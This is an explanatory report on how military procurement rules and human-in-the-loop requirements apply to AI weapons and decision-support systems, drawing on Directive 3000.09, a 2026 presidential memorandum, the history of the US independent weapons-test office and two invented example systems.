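# What procurement rules and human-in-the-loop requirements are for in military AI, and how to apply them to systems whose behaviour is hard to predict

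## The rules and the systems they govern

Procurement rules govern how armed forces specify, test, approve, buy and update their weapons and software. Many armed forces also require, or publicly promise, that a person decides on the use of force. Most of these rules date from a time when equipment behaved in battle much as it had on the test range. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this less certain, because a system that learned its behaviour from data may act differently in situations that its training and tests left out.

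Such systems are no longer rare. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of them, all AI weapons or tools. The ten projects include work on identifying targets automatically, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.

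### How a military buys a system

A purchase begins when commanders report something that their forces cannot do, or cannot do well enough. Staff turn this need into a requirement, a written statement of what the equipment must do and under what conditions. The buying office then signs a contract with a supplier, who develops or delivers the product. Testers check it first against its specification (developmental testing) and then with ordinary troops in conditions close to combat (operational testing). Officials decide whether the results justify using it, and lawyers examine whether forces may lawfully do so. Once approved, the system can be fielded, which in American usage means put into operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. After fielding, it receives new software, data and missions. If a change is material, meaning so large that earlier tests and approvals no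 longer cover it, the system returns to an earlier stage.

Military systems usually need more than one approval. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered faster approval of counter-drone systems in a memo that targeted four sources of delay. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists these as permission to operate and connect to networks, access to radio spectrum, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews. The stages also do not always come in order. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes Project Agincourt, a Pentagon plan for buying autonomous systems. Under the plan, officials would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to choose which systems to expand and which to cut. Some of the evidence would then arrive only after troops had used the system in combat, which makes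 it hard to apply any rule that requires complete evidence at approval.

### Loops, weapons and advice

People usually describe the human role in these systems by its place in a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts by itself and nobody can step in.

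The words "a given action" matter because a weapon can have a human in the loop for one step and not for another, so anyone who asks whether it has one needs to specify the step. Suppose a pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a missile that homes in on it with its own seeker. The pilot was in the loop for the decision to attack, but may have no way to call the missile back after launch.

The same weapon can also move between arrangements. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, gives the example of the Phalanx in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). This rapid-fire gun has protected US Navy ships from missiles and aircraft since 1980. Normally an operator controls it directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode that engages them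 faster than a human could.

American policy instead sorts weapons by who selects the target. Once an operator activates it, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning an operator can intervene to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Under the policy's glossary, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. An operator who tells a weapon to attack any tank of a given model has therefore left the selection to the machine.

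The Pentagon's categories correspond only roughly to the loop terms. Semi-autonomous systems match "in the loop", operator-supervised systems match "on the loop", and autonomous systems without supervision match "out of the loop". A homing missile, for example, is semi-autonomous but may be beyond anyone's control in its last seconds. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, regards the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

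A decision-support system, by contrast, finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person, who may then order a strike with any available weapon. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promised commanders faster information from a network of AI agents, with human judgment still at the centre of each targeting decision. Such software has a human in the loop by definition, but the definition does not specify how much that person contributes.

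### Three duties in the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, which American documents call the law of war, applies to every weapon and targeting tool. Three of its duties directly affect what tests and human decisions have to achieve. Their standard wording is in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts all three duties in some form.

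- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell fighters from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and direct their attacks only at the military ones.
- **Proportionality.** Attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions in attack.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose means and methods that keep harm to civilians low. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

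A machine's measured accuracy helps much more with some of these duties than with others. Distinction is partly a matter of recognition, and testers can count how often software mistakes a lorry for a tank. Proportionality requires an estimate of military advantage, which depends on the commander's plan as well as on what a camera can see. The duty to cancel lasts until the strike itself, so it matters who or what can still notice a change on the ground and act on it.

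### Directive 3000.09

The best-known national rule on autonomous weapons is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Horowitz calls the 2012 version the world's first policy on autonomous weapon systems. The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and any system that is not a weapon.

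Its stated aim is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The 2023 glossary defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Its definition of "failure" includes human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as malfunctions and coding errors, so a weapon can "fail" in this sense even when every component works. The glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives.

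The central requirement is that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing, training and doctrine must give enough confidence that the weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts, and that it is robust enough to keep failures few and their consequences small. They must also give enough confidence that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time, area and other constraints the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator.

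When the department reissued the directive, its news service reported that the core was unchanged and gave new technology and a changed security environment as reasons for the update (Garamone (2023), *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The central sentence is nearly identical in the two versions, but the drafters changed other wording that matters for unpredictable systems. The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated, while the 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence" of it. The newer phrase is more realistic, since nobody can test a learning system in every situation it might meet. It also raises the question of how much confidence is sufficient, for which the directive gives no figure. The 2023 version also added geographic area to the constraints on an engagement, where the 2012 version had mentioned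 only time.

The directive does not set a general human-in-the-loop rule. The phrase does not appear in it, and Horowitz writes that the omission was intentional. The directive also defines weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention and sets out how officials may approve them, so it can hardly forbid them. According to Horowitz, the required judgment can come well before the weapon fires. He gives the hypothetical example of a future uncrewed aircraft authorised to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone. The commander who authorises the mission exercises the judgment and is accountable for the result, and the aircraft fires on the bombers it identifies.

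Officials still often speak as if the rule existed. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026, in a report carried by NDTV, that the department makes sure a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The same report described a revised American targeting doctrine, approved that April, that anticipates systems with a human on the loop, in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

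Horowitz offers two explanations for the mismatch. Senior leaders in a very large organisation sometimes misstate policy. Alternatively, "the loop" may refer to a whole operation, where a person always approves the mission and sends the forces, or to a single shot, where human approval is not guaranteed. If the official meant the whole operation, the assurance can be true, but a buyer still cannot tell from it whether a person will approve each strike. Horowitz is not neutral, since he wants the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster and considers the supposed rule an obstacle, but his account of the policy matches its text. The one real exception he notes is the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, which commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

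An officer who writes "human in the loop" into a specification in the belief that the directive requires it is adding a condition that the directive does not contain. The condition may be a very good one, but the officer needs to justify it on other grounds.

Allies use different wording, but it is no more exact. The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, lists several formulas. British defence policy on AI calls for "appropriate human oversight", and a wider British policy statement refers to "meaningful human control" achieved through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles call for appropriate levels of judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. According to Horowitz, the United States has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", arguing that it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. An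 engineer could not determine from any of these formulas by itself where to put an approval button, or whether to build one.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced the previous administration's memorandum on the subject and rests on four pillars:

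- **Adoption:** agencies are to speed up their use of AI and remove unnecessary barriers to deploying it.
- **Adaptation:** they are to fit commercial or open-source AI to their own purposes, and build or customise systems themselves where commercial products will not do.
- **Assurance:** they are to see that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable and operates within law and policy, and that no supplier can disable or alter it without the government's approval.
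- **Accountability:** commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible for protecting civil liberties, and agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

The four adjectives in the assurance pillar have specific definitions. *Reliability* is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. *Robustness* is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. A target recogniser that works very well in the desert where it was trained, but badly in snow, may be reliable without being robust. *Steerability* is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. A system can be steerable without being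 controllable if engineers have shaped its objectives well but have no means of correcting it in flight.

The memorandum sets no threshold for any of the four. It ordered defence and intelligence officials to submit standard methods of testing and evaluation within 120 days. It also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. The updated directive is supposed to secure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, described a memo that calls for faster use of AI while acknowledging a need for oversight of autonomous weapons. Whether these two aims are compatible depends largely on what counts as an "unnecessary" barrier under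 the first pillar, and judging that requires knowing what each test or approval was supposed to prevent.

### Two invented systems

Two invented examples show how differently these rules apply to different products. Neither describes a real system, and the numbers are only illustrative.

**Example A (invented)** is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. An operator launches it towards a 5 km by 5 km area. It searches there for 30 minutes for armoured vehicles, and when its software recognises one, it attacks without further approval. Example A is an autonomous weapon system under Directive 3000.09 because it is sent to attack a class of target rather than a specific group. It also needs approval from top Pentagon officials because it goes out to attack rather than defending a base or a ship.

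Nobody is in the loop for the strike. An operator might be on the loop if the designers provide a data link for watching and aborting the attack, but enemy jamming could cut that link halfway through the flight. People certainly decide whether to launch, where, for how long and against what, so much of the legal burden falls on the launch decision. The commander has to judge beforehand what else may be moving in the square over the next half hour, including ambulances and farm machinery, and cannot assume that anyone will be able to call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside a tank.

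**Example B (invented)** is an assistant that runs on a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It works through incoming intelligence and nominates 200 targets a shift. A human is in the loop for every target, because an officer must approve each one before a strike. Example B is a stand-alone decision-support system, not a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it. The assurance pillar of NSPM-11 does apply, because it covers all the AI that national security agencies adopt. The officers also remain bound by distinction, proportionality and precautions.

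Bringing Example B under the directive would not obviously help, given how the directive defines unintended engagements, the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose the assistant misreads a report and nominates a family's house as a command post, and an officer believes it and approves the strike. The missile hits the building the officer meant to hit, so this is not an unintended engagement, at least under the first part of the definition.

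## Finding out what a procurement rule is for

Anyone who has to apply a procurement rule to Example A or Example B needs to know which harm the rule exists to prevent. The wording often gives little help. Directive 3000.09 states its aim, but many rules only list who must test, sign or report what. An official who knows nothing else about such a rule cannot tell a harmless shortcut from one that defeats the whole exercise. Four steps usually recover the purpose:

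1. Read the stated aim, if there is one, along with the definitions and the list of people who must receive the result.
2. Find the failure that prompted the rule. Hearings and audits from before the rule took effect are the best evidence. Supporters and opponents who write years later tend to simplify the story, so check their dates.
3. Ask whom the rule protects. It may be the troops who use the equipment, the taxpayers who fund it, the legislators who vote the money, or people near the target.
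4. Ask what would go wrong without the rule. Look for a programme that went ahead without it, or a case in which applying it changed the result.

The American rule that an independent office must oversee operational tests is a good one to practise on, because hearings and audits record its origin in detail.

### How Congress came to create a test office

From the late 1960s, critics attacked the Pentagon's testing. According to the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), testers often worked under the organisation developing the weapon, and their results almost never went directly to decision-makers. In 1971 Congress required the Pentagon to send it operational test results. The deputy defence secretary also told each service to have a command independent of the developers run its operational tests.

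The complaints continued in 1983, when Congress's audit office, GAO, testified to senators. *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation* (Conahan, 1983) listed weapons that the services had pushed ahead on thin or unfavourable evidence. The Air Force approved new B-52 bomber electronics for production eleven months before operational testing began, and the testers then had too few simulators of enemy radars and jammers. The test manager told the auditors he could not be satisfied that the system would counter the threat. Navy testers recommended against approving the F/A-18 aircraft for the attack role, partly because of its short range, but the Navy still recommended full production. The Army also went ahead with the Pershing II and Patriot missiles, the M-1 tank and the Sergeant York gun after tests found major problems.

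The Sergeant York carried twin 40 mm radar-directed guns on a tank chassis and was supposed to protect front-line troops from helicopters and aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for $4.04 billion. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) describes how the Army tried to get the gun quickly by supervising the contractors very lightly, testing less than usual before production, and starting production while development continued. The contract, which Ford Aerospace won in May 1981, gave the Army options to buy guns at fixed prices, and the options fell due on set dates regardless of test results.

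Connor (1984), another GAO official, told the Senate that a check begun in November 1981 found earlier faults still uncorrected. A seven-month government reliability test was then cancelled because the prototype was not fit for the Army's testers, and the project manager and the contractor ran a smaller version of the test together. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* called the cancellation "disconcerting" in January 1983, but the Army had already begun buying guns.

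Newspapers were reporting one failed weapon test after another. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, a 2025 defence of the test office, credits this coverage to Pentagon insiders who passed evidence to journalists. Senator David Pryor's staff met some of them and drafted an amendment to create a testing director outside the acquisition bureaucracy. The director would report to the defence secretary and Congress without the services editing the findings first. Pentagon leaders and the defence industry opposed the amendment, but the Republican-majority Senate passed it 91 to 5, according to POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015). President Reagan signed it into law on 24 September 1983.

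By law, a major programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until the director has reported whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Sergeant York was the new office's first big case. In a six-month test of contract compliance, completed in May 1985, the gun met 141 of 163 specifications. The operational test that followed was the first to try it in a realistic battlefield setting. The Army concluded that the gun performed significantly better than the weapon it would replace. The new director, John Krings, concluded that it was only marginally better than other available air defences, ineffective at its mission and not in working order often enough. The defence secretary accepted Krings's view and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, after Ford had delivered 64 guns. However, Krings had written to a congressman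 that the live-fire trials had "significant" limitations, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported.

The cancellation of the Sergeant York came almost two years after the law that created the test office, so it can't have prompted the law. In 1983 the gun was one of several examples of a service pressing on despite bad results. Opponents of the office have also mixed up the order. The Washington Examiner's *They Only Say No* has the reformers' campaign becoming unstoppable after the 1986 midterm elections, three years after the law passed.

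### Whom the test rule protects

The record suggests that the problem was incentives more than a shortage of tests. The National Research Council explains that programme managers win promotion by getting their programme to its next milestone, so their staff have a reason to hold back results that might delay or end the programme. The Council calls this incentive "a primary motivation" for creating the office. Congress therefore gave the director a duty to report but no power to stop production. The rule works if decision-makers hear the test results from someone who doesn't benefit when those results are good.

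Officials can obey a rule's wording and completely miss its purpose. In 1987, GAO found that many of the office's supposedly independent reports repeated the services' own documents word for word. By 1998, the office relied less heavily on the services' test reports, according to the National Research Council.

In *Operational Test and Evaluation*, a Senate speech against an attempt to abolish the office, Pryor (1995) argued that it protected the troops who would otherwise go to war with faulty weapons and the taxpayers who would pay for them. He did not mention civilians near a target. The Pentagon's definitions also leave them out, since "effective" refers to accomplishing the mission and "suitable" covers matters such as reliability, safety and maintenance. A test plan that satisfies this rule may therefore omit the harm that most worries people about Example A.

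The last step is to ask what would go wrong without the rule, and GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) provides a useful comparison. It studied 13 weapons and found that the Pentagon's operational testing office had repeatedly obtained more testing, and more realistic testing, than the services had proposed. When the office made soldiers carry Javelin anti-tank missiles a representative distance before firing, missiles failed to leave the launch tube, and the Army traced the fault to a wiring harness. Service officials complained that much of the extra testing was unnecessary or beyond their resources, but GAO sided with the office because it had reduced uncertainty before full production. The study is good evidence that independent oversight changes tests, though it did not measure how many casualties the changes prevented.

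### The purposes of the other rules

The same questions work on the rest of the rulebook, and the same few programmes supply most of the answers.

Written requirements exist to get forces what they need, so meeting a requirement is useful only if it describes the job the equipment has to do. The Army gave the designers of the Sergeant York gun 12 fixed requirements and 43 that they could trade away to save money, and Ford gave up night vision. The finished gun met most of its detailed specifications but could not do its job.

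Competition gives the buyer a fair price and some protection against exaggerated offers. Where only one supplier can bid, cost disclosure partly replaces competition, since the supplier has to show the buyer what the work costs. Ford offered fixed prices for the Sergeant York gun while it still had a rival, and GAO credited those prices with keeping costs steady. But the favourable prices also gave officials a reason to keep buying on schedule when they knew the gun had serious faults. The contract included a warranty against design defects, which was unusual at the time, but it only covered the specifications under controlled conditions and didn't guarantee performance in battle.

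Safety certification protects a military's own people from their equipment. The C-17 transport aircraft shows what can happen if certification comes late. The Air Force wanted to commit to full production before deciding on the plane's use in airdrops, but the test office insisted on dropping part of a brigade first. The tests showed that turbulence behind C-17s flying in close formation could make parachutes swing, partly deflate or collapse. In 1997 the Army had still not approved mass drops of paratroopers from that formation.

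Configuration control means recording exactly which version of a product exists and approving every change to it, so that forces receive the version that was tested. After the Javelin's first operational test in 1993, the Army made more than 50 design changes. It argued that technical tests were enough to show the missile was still fit for combat, and planned no further operational test until more than a year after full production began. The test office insisted on one before full production, and the missile passed. The Army could then call the retest a waste, but nobody could have known beforehand that the missile would pass.

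Reports to the legislature let elected representatives control public money. The Army planned to test the durability of the Sergeant York gun by firing 15,000 rounds and driving it 4,000 miles, but it fired only about 3,600 rounds and drove it less than 300 miles. Connor testified that the summary for Congress noted only that there had been fewer test events than planned. In a wider review, GAO found that the Pentagon had given Congress a misleading picture of the weapons by omitting or misrepresenting results.

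### Speed as a purpose

Delay can kill too. At the test office's insistence, the Army compared its new AH-64D Apache helicopter with the older AH-64A in exercises. The new model was about eight times more survivable and had no friendly-fire incidents, against 34 for the old one. Each extra year of approvals would have kept crews in the worse aircraft. (The Army has these figures only because someone insisted on the comparison.)

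Senator William Roth, who co-wrote the 1983 law, accepted the point from the start. Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019) quotes him as telling the June 1983 hearing that moving fast had many benefits, "as long as we have an independent check". Other supporters denied that speed and independent testing were in conflict. *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* (Asman 1983), a Heritage Foundation paper, argued that an independent office would delay only weapons that do not work. Asman overlooks the time testers must also spend on weapons that turn out to be fine, as they did with the Javelin.

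AI strengthens the case for fast procurement. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the example of Ukraine. Russian jamming cuts the links to remotely controlled drones there, so Ukrainian forces have turned to drones that can carry out part of an attack by themselves. Such an advantage may last only months before the enemy finds a countermeasure. The F-35 fighter, by contrast, went from concept in the mid-1990s to first deliveries in 2011.

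Skipping tests to save time can itself cause delays. The Army expected the Sergeant York gun to be ready six and a half years after the programme began, but by the end it was projecting ten. Without performance data from the missing tests, the Army had trouble defending its budget, and losing the purchases planned for 1981 delayed the programme by about a year and a half. Even so, the gun was on course to arrive sooner than most of seven other large Army systems, which had averaged 12 years. GAO concluded that the Army should keep trying to buy faster, as long as it matched the schedule to the technology and tested enough to find major shortcomings before production started. GAO's records list these recommendations as never implemented, because the programme had ended.

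### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Recent American reforms rest largely on the argument from speed. In 2025 Congress considered two large acquisition bills, the House's SPEED Act and the Senate's FoRGED Act. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) calls both transformational. Congress then wrote what a Senate summary calls "generational acquisition reform" into the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year. In August 2025 the Pentagon revised a pilot programme for buying "anything as a service". When a military buys AI this way, the supplier provides continuous updates as well as the software. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The presidential memorandum followed in June, and Hegseth's order on counter-drone approvals in September.

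Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created on 30 September 2026, goes furthest. Its small Pentagon team is led by Owen West, until then head of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who had led the development of uncrewed systems. According to the National Law Review, the team is to prototype an acquisition process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers and prioritises rapid testing and fielding. It is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, due by 1 October 2027. The approach, which Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", moves buying decisions and money closer to front-line units. In an October letter, West and Strasiser promised that systems would "not be declared ready on paper", but they gave no date for the start of operational testing, MeriTalk reported.

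Some of the powers that Hegseth wants for the command may need legislation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that requires the team to discuss those powers with Congress by the end of the year. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

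Critics see several losses in this shift. Before these reforms, the Stimson Center objected to Pentagon plans for combining developmental and operational testing. It argued that testers who help to develop a weapon acquire a stake in its success, and that testing components separately can miss faults in the whole. Christopher Collins, one of the officials behind the plans, had argued that testing in sequence uncovers problems too late. Stimson agrees that this happens but blames unrealistic budgets and schedules. The history of the Sergeant York supports both sides. Its designers used proven radars and guns but had trouble making them work together. Only a test of the whole system can show that kind of fault, as Stimson's argument implies, and the Army found it much too late, which is the problem Collins described.

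Goussac and Boulanin worry that if governments treat speed and responsible use as a trade-off, they may cut the processes that carry out their legal obligations. Field reports that legislators in Congress, by contrast, think the Pentagon has failed to use the flexibility they have already granted, and that the Senate's bill for 2027 would add reporting requirements and restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives. If the legislators are right, the old rules were not the only reason for the delays.

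Agincourt's arrangements for independent testing are still unsettled. According to the National Law Review, the team is expected to handle development testing, while a separate Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare handles operational testing, training and deployment. This would keep the developers from judging their own systems, but the task force would be judging systems it was also responsible for deploying. A rival Senate proposal would create a robotics command with its own budget line and operational test authority. That would put money and testing under one commander, which is uncomfortably close to the arrangement Congress tried to break up in 1983.

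The 1983 law still applies, but mainly to major programmes, and cheap drones that units buy in small batches may not qualify. According to the legal-text site PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, the director can designate other programmes as major. For a buyer under Agincourt, whether the director uses that power may matter more than anything in the project's own documents.

Few tests are as realistic as the combat results that Agincourt would rely on, but those results are only as accurate as the investigations that follow the strikes. If Example B nominates a family's house as a target and a missile destroys it, the strike will look like a success until someone investigates who was inside.

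### What the rules take for granted

Traditional procurement, according to Goussac and Boulanin, assumes that needs stay stable, that the supplier delivers a finished product, and that the same inputs produce the same results, so that tests predict performance. None of these assumptions was ever entirely true. A chart in Conahan's testimony shows, for example, that in 1981 American testers had no simulators for enemy airborne jammers. Machine learning makes the assumptions even less accurate, because engineers often cannot explain how a system gets from input to output, and so cannot easily tell where it might fail next.

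| Rule | Purpose | What it assumes about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Buy what forces need | Buyers can specify the need in advance, and it stays the same |
| Independent operational testing | Stop the seller or the programme from grading itself | Tests resemble use, so past behaviour predicts later behaviour |
| Competition and cost disclosure | Get a fair price and honest offers | Buyers can compare and price a finished product |
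| Safety certification | Protect one's own troops | Engineers can list the ways in which it may fail |
| Configuration control | Field what testers tested | The product stays frozen between approved changes |
| Reports to the legislature | Keep public money under elected control | Results from one date still describe the system later |

Example A satisfies the first assumption reasonably well. A buyer can specify what counts as an armoured vehicle, the size of the search area and the length of the search, and can freeze the software at least until enemy countermeasures force an update. But the tests won't fully resemble use, because an enemy will hide vehicles and build decoys in ways the testers never thought of, and the search area may contain farm machinery unlike anything in the training data. Safety certification has a similar gap. Engineers can show that the warhead will not explode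 during launch, but they will struggle to list every condition in which the software might mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one.

Example B breaks nearly all of them. Buyers can demand accurate nominations, but they cannot list in advance every kind of report the assistant will read or every way it could misread one. If the supplier replaces the underlying language model, testers will not have examined the version in use, and the figures Congress received will describe the old one. Tests also imitate the work poorly, because testers can score the assistant on old intelligence reports for which they already know which buildings were command posts, while an officer working through 200 new nominations does not have that information.

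## Finding out what a human decision is for

A requirement that a person approve each strike needs to be examined in the same way as a procurement rule. It doesn't state what harm the approval should prevent, so nobody can tell from the wording whether an officer who has two minutes and a machine-written summary satisfies it.

Three American law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, observe that policymakers who insist on a human rarely explain what they want that human to do. They identify nine possible roles, and one person may fill several of them:

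- **Corrective:** catching factual errors, adjusting a general answer to unusual circumstances, or countering bias.
- **Resilience:** taking over or stopping the system when it malfunctions.
- **Justificatory:** giving reasons for the decision.
- **Dignitary:** showing respect for the people whom the decision affects.
- **Accountability:** giving others someone to blame or sue.
- **Stand-in:** showing that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.
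- **Friction:** slowing the system down.
- **Warm body:** keeping a human in a job.
- **Interface:** helping other people use the system.

Their examples come mostly from civilian life, and some of the roles change in war. A prisoner can ask why a board refused parole and contest the answer, but the target of an air strike can't, so a commander explains the decision to superiors, investigators and allies. The law of armed conflict also places duties directly on the people who plan or decide on an attack, so an officer who weighs civilian harm is carrying out a legal duty as well as checking a machine. And because an enemy may retaliate, governments need someone to keep force within the limits they intended, which the resilience role only partly covers.

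Protecting someone's job or needing someone to work an awkward interface is a poor reason to put a person in charge of a strike, but buyers should watch for both motives. Crootof and colleagues warn that people often say a human is needed to correct errors when the real aim is to protect jobs, and they mention fighter pilots among those who resist being replaced.

That leaves seven purposes, which demand very different things of the person.

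| Purpose | What the person must have |
|---|---|
| Catching errors | Time to check, information from outside the system, the skill to interpret it, and the power to stop the attack |
| Making the legal judgements | Knowledge of the plan, the civilians likely to be present and the weapon's likely behaviour; legal competence or advice; the power to change or cancel the attack |
| Giving someone to hold responsible | A recorded name for the paperwork; real knowledge and power for the blame to be fair |
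| Respecting the people targeted | Enough time and information to consider them as people, though philosophers dispute this |
| Keeping force under command and preventing escalation | Delegated authority, current orders, political knowledge, and a working way to halt or recall the weapon |
| Slowing action down | A minimum time for each decision, and no special knowledge |
| Winning public and allied trust | A part in the decision that matches what officials say about it |

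### Checking, judging and commanding

Example B nominates 200 targets a shift. If one officer checks them all in eight hours without a break, each gets 2.4 minutes. Extra time won't help much if the officer sees only the assistant's summary of a report it misread. To catch that mistake, the officer needs independent evidence, such as drone footage of the building or the opinion of an analyst who hasn't seen the nomination.

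Human review can also reduce a system's errors and still leave many. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. As Crootof and colleagues recount, an audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when it worked alone, and 44 per cent were wrong when a person reviewed them. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the reviewers helped.

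Legal judgement requires different knowledge from spotting an error. An officer could recognise that a "command post" is a family's house without knowing about the day's operation. To weigh the value of destroying a real command post against the harm to its neighbours, the officer must know the commander's plan, which the assistant's confidence score does not contain. With Example A, the commander must make this judgement before launch. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where. The commander therefore needs the munition's error rates and a good idea of the traffic in the square, and must be free to shorten the search or choose another weapon.

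An attack can be accurate and lawful and still be one the government does not want. Suppose Example A finds enemy tanks during ceasefire talks, and the government wants no attacks that afternoon. The operator can't learn this from a sharper picture of the tanks. A person assigned to prevent such attacks must know the current orders and be able to send the weapon a command to stop, but may never need to look at the image.

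Friction is the purpose that requires least of the person deciding. If an army required ten minutes for each of Example B's nominations, one officer could approve at most 48 in eight hours, however little the officer knew. The delay might allow new intelligence to arrive or a diplomat to call, though nobody would want it on a ship under missile attack. A timer would impose the same delay, so an army that wants only friction doesn't need a human for it.

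Trust is harder to specify because it depends on whose trust is needed. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. The source of the data affected their opinions far more than who or what decided. That study did not concern air strikes, so it is only weak evidence that human approval reassures the public. Allies who share targets or fight alongside a system are likely to want more than reassurance, since their own officers may have to answer for the results.

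### One arrangement, several effects

If an army moved the approval of Example B's targets from a targeting officer to a general, the change would strengthen command, because the general knows the political limits and can refuse without fear of a superior. But it would probably weaken error-checking, because the general would have less time for each target and be further from the raw intelligence. Moving approval down to a junior analyst would have the opposite effects.

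Example A presents a different conflict, between catching errors and withstanding enemy interference. If its designers add a data link and require approval before each attack, an operator may notice the bus beside the tank. But the enemy may jam the link, and a munition that needs approval to attack is useless once it loses contact. If the designers let it attack by itself when the link fails, the enemy can remove the human from the decision by jamming the link. The designers could instead use the link only to send an abort command. This preserves some error-checking, but an intruder might use the link to call off real attacks.

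The 2.4-minute approval is most useful as a record. It puts an officer's name beside every target and lets a minister truthfully say that a human approved each one, but it gives the officer little chance of catching a mistake. If an army claims to be protecting civilians, and not just keeping a record, it has to give the officer more time or cut the number of nominated targets. Crootof and colleagues accept that a government might sometimes tolerate worse decisions to respect human dignity, though they call this debatable. They are more critical of lowering performance merely to have someone take the liability.

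### Nuclear launch

With nuclear weapons, the danger of an accidental or unauthorised launch outweighs nearly everything that speed could gain. The American commitment to human involvement in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz notes as an exception, covers "informing and executing" the president's decisions as well as the decisions themselves. According to DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), a 2024 White House framework on AI turned this commitment into a prohibition, forbidding agencies to use AI intended to remove a human from these steps. The Biden administration issued both documents, and the framework accompanied the memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced.

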